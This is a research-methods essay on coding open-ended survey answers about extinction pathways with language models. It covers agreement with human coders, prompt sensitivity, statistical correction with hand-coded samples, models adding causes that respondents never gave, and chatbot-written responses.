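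*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared models' agreement with human coders to the human coders' agreement with one another, using political texts instead of survey answers. Three doctoral students and 13 models each coded 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an alpha of between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the seven harder tasks, the students' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. The students had no training or practice in the tasks, so professional coders would probably have agreed with one another more.

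Models disagreed with each other mostly about the texts that people also disagreed about. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague coding scheme, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. Bad rules may therefore cause much of what looks like bad coding. A team with little time could run several models and have people reread only the answers the models disagree about.

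Some answers will stay ambiguous under any rule. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, where the low end excludes all the ambiguous answers from the category and the high end includes them all. If 60 of 1,000 people clearly describe a disease and another 30 write "a virus" in a way that could mean a computer virus, the range is 6% to 9%.

Models can also agree with each other and all be wrong. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), researchers accepted a set of codes without further review if three models chose it independently, which happened for 58.9% of 756 survey answers. They warned that this agreement shows the coding is consistent, but not that people would agree with it. *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (2026) gives an example of this danger. Four models that largely agreed about the emotions in students' survey answers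 all found "love" more often than "joy", perhaps because people on social media say they love everything.

Human coders can share mistakes too. In Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues' *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three trained people and five models applied 72 codes to teachers' messages. The people's sets of codes overlapped more with each other (0.52) than with the models' (0.30). But an expert who compared pairs of code sets without knowing where they came from preferred the human set 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. A single expert can be wrong, so this doesn't prove the models were as good as the people. It shows that low agreement with human coders isn't enough to call a model's coding worse.

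### The choice of model and prompt

Two reasonable teams could choose different models or word the instructions differently and get different results from the same answers. In the German study, giving the model an example for each category raised the scores of the two smaller models, Llama and Mistral, by 0.18 but barely affected GPT-4o's. Running GPT-4o twice with the same instructions gave nearly identical codes, including the wrong ones, so repeating a run doesn't test accuracy.

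Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices change a study's conclusions. They had 18 models code texts for 37 tasks from published research and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing than another's. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, most often by missing a real difference. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, someone willing to cheat could get a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

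Current models are stronger than any of these and would probably make fewer mistakes, but researchers could still try several and report the most exciting result. A team that wants to know whether Republicans are more likely than Democrats to expect extinction by disease should therefore choose its model and prompt before looking at the answer.

### Correcting a model with a hand-coded sample

Researchers don't have to choose between a model that codes everything and people who code a little. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compares the two best-known ways of combining them, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. In both, the model codes every answer, people code a subset, and the difference between the two on that subset corrects the full result. For a simple percentage,

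corrected share = model's share of all answers + (people's share of the sample − model's share of the sample)

Suppose a model codes 5,000 answers and puts 9.25% under disease. People then code a random 400 of them and put 20 (5%) under disease, while the model put 37 of the same 400 (9.25%) there. The corrected share is 9.25 + (5 − 9.25) = 5%. Unlike the earlier formula, this correction doesn't require separate estimates of *s* and *f*.

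The correction removes the bias, but in this example the model adds no precision. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, and the 400 hand-coded answers alone would have given 5% with a margin of 2.1. If the model wrongly included only 0.5% of the other answers instead of 5%, the margin would fall to about 1.1 points, and using the model to code all 5,000 answers would have been worthwhile. Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off. In their tests, the corrections reduced false alarms to the normal rate but increased the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points.

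*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises that hand-coding 5% to 10% of the texts is typically enough. That may be true for common categories, but in a survey of 1,000 people it means 50 to 100 answers, of which only about three to five would be about a mechanism that 5% of people mention. Design-based supervised learning can help because it allows people to hand-code a larger share of some kinds of answer than others, as long as they record each answer's chance of selection. A sample with extra rare answers can then be used for both the check and the correction.

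It can also help to keep the model's probabilities instead of only its final codes. A model may give a 55% probability that "a virus" means a disease, and recording that as a 1 discards the uncertainty. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that keeping the probabilities can make the corrected estimates noticeably more precise. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists Python and R packages that do these corrections, so a small team doesn't need to program them.

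### When the model fills in the pathway

Language models may be especially prone to breaking the rule against adding a cause of death that the respondent didn't give, because their training data includes many stories and essays in which AI kills everyone. Given the answer "robots take over", a model can easily enter weapons as the means, even though the respondent didn't mention them.

Ordinary instructions can make this worse. To avoid blanks, von der Heyde and colleagues told their models to make their "best guess, even if it is hard". That was sensible for coding people's reasons for taking a survey, but for coding mechanisms it encourages a model to supply one that the respondent didn't give. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, 500 were bare assertions and 250 named a mechanism. A model that invented a mechanism for one bare assertion in ten would raise the share of replies coded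 as naming a mechanism from 25% to 30%. If it usually guessed nuclear weapons, that category would grow by nearly five percentage points.

There is little evidence on whether models overinterpret answers more than people do. One coder in Bergmann and colleagues' study complained that the model read too much into short answers. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), however, human coders overinterpreted too, and models came closer than they did to the reference codes on short sentences. Neither study involved answers about extinction.

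*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) offers a useful set of labels for this problem. It separates causal links that a text states directly from links that follow logically from it and links that are possible but weakly supported. Applied to some invented answers, they would work like this:

| Answer | Means the model enters | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
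| "no jobs, so people starve" | Loss of food | Stated |
| "it shuts down all the farms" | Loss of food | Follows logically |
| "robots take over" | Weapons | Stretched |
| "Skynet" | Nuclear weapons | Stretched |

A strict scheme would accept only stated links. That seems too strict for the answer about farms, since closing them all is another way of saying that food is lost. Researchers could count acceptable answers with stated and unstated links separately and publish both figures.

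They can also make the model quote the words that name the means, and leave the column blank if there are none. A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the answer, and a person can quickly read down the list to catch cases where the model quoted "take over" as if it named a weapon. As a further test, they could mix in 100 invented answers that contain no mechanism and count how many the model codes as having one. That would give a direct estimate of *f* for this mistake.

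### Answers written by chatbots

Even perfect coding can't help if the respondent didn't write the answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 on Prolific and a similar site, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as probably using a chatbot. With about 50 people in each group, the true figure for Prolific could be anywhere from 3% to 19%, but the gap between the sites is too big to be chance. They also cite estimates from elsewhere that are higher than 8%, including a survey in which 34% of participants admitted using a language model.

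The Existential Risk Observatory and Rethink Priorities both recruited respondents through Prolific. Their figures are probably fairly safe from chatbot-written answers, because typing "nuclear war" is quicker than asking a chatbot for a cause of extinction. Respondents may be more tempted to use a chatbot when asked how AI could cause extinction, because a proper answer takes a few sentences.

Xu and Malkin identified most suspected chatbot users by their copying and pasting. Their survey page recorded when someone either copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in text from outside, or pasted an answer to every open-ended question. They also asked people whether they had used AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted it, but 38.8% on Mechanical Turk did. Two people who judged the answers by eye mostly reached the same conclusions but missed 11 of the flagged participants. It also helped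 to ask participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants.

None of these signals is proof. Someone may write an answer in another program and paste it in, or use a chatbot only to fix the grammar of their own answer. Others could retype a chatbot's answer and avoid detection.

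Chatbot answers would probably make people's ideas about pathways look more detailed and more alike than they are. On one of Xu and Malkin's questions, the suspected chatbot answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest, and they were more alike in meaning. A chatbot answering the how question would probably give a starter, a reason and several means in tidy sentences, and much the same ones each time.

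A few such answers could transform a rare category. Suppose 6% of people who write their own answers mention disease, but 90% of chatbot answers do. If chatbots wrote 8% of the answers, the total for disease would be

0.92 × 6% + 0.08 × 90% = 12.7%

which is more than double, and over half of the mentions would come from chatbots. A researcher might conclude that the public had developed a detailed and widely shared fear of engineered viruses. Coder agreement wouldn't give any warning. It would probably rise, because polished answers that spell everything out are easy to code.

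Prevention seems to work better on some sites than others. Xu and Malkin asked a group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them. On Mechanical Turk they blocked copying and pasting instead, but an estimated 27.5% or more of participants still used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" or "traffic jam". A survey about extinction should therefore ask people to answer in their own words and record pasting with their consent. It should publish its percentages both with and without the flagged answers, because dropping those answers would also remove people who only wanted help with their spelling.
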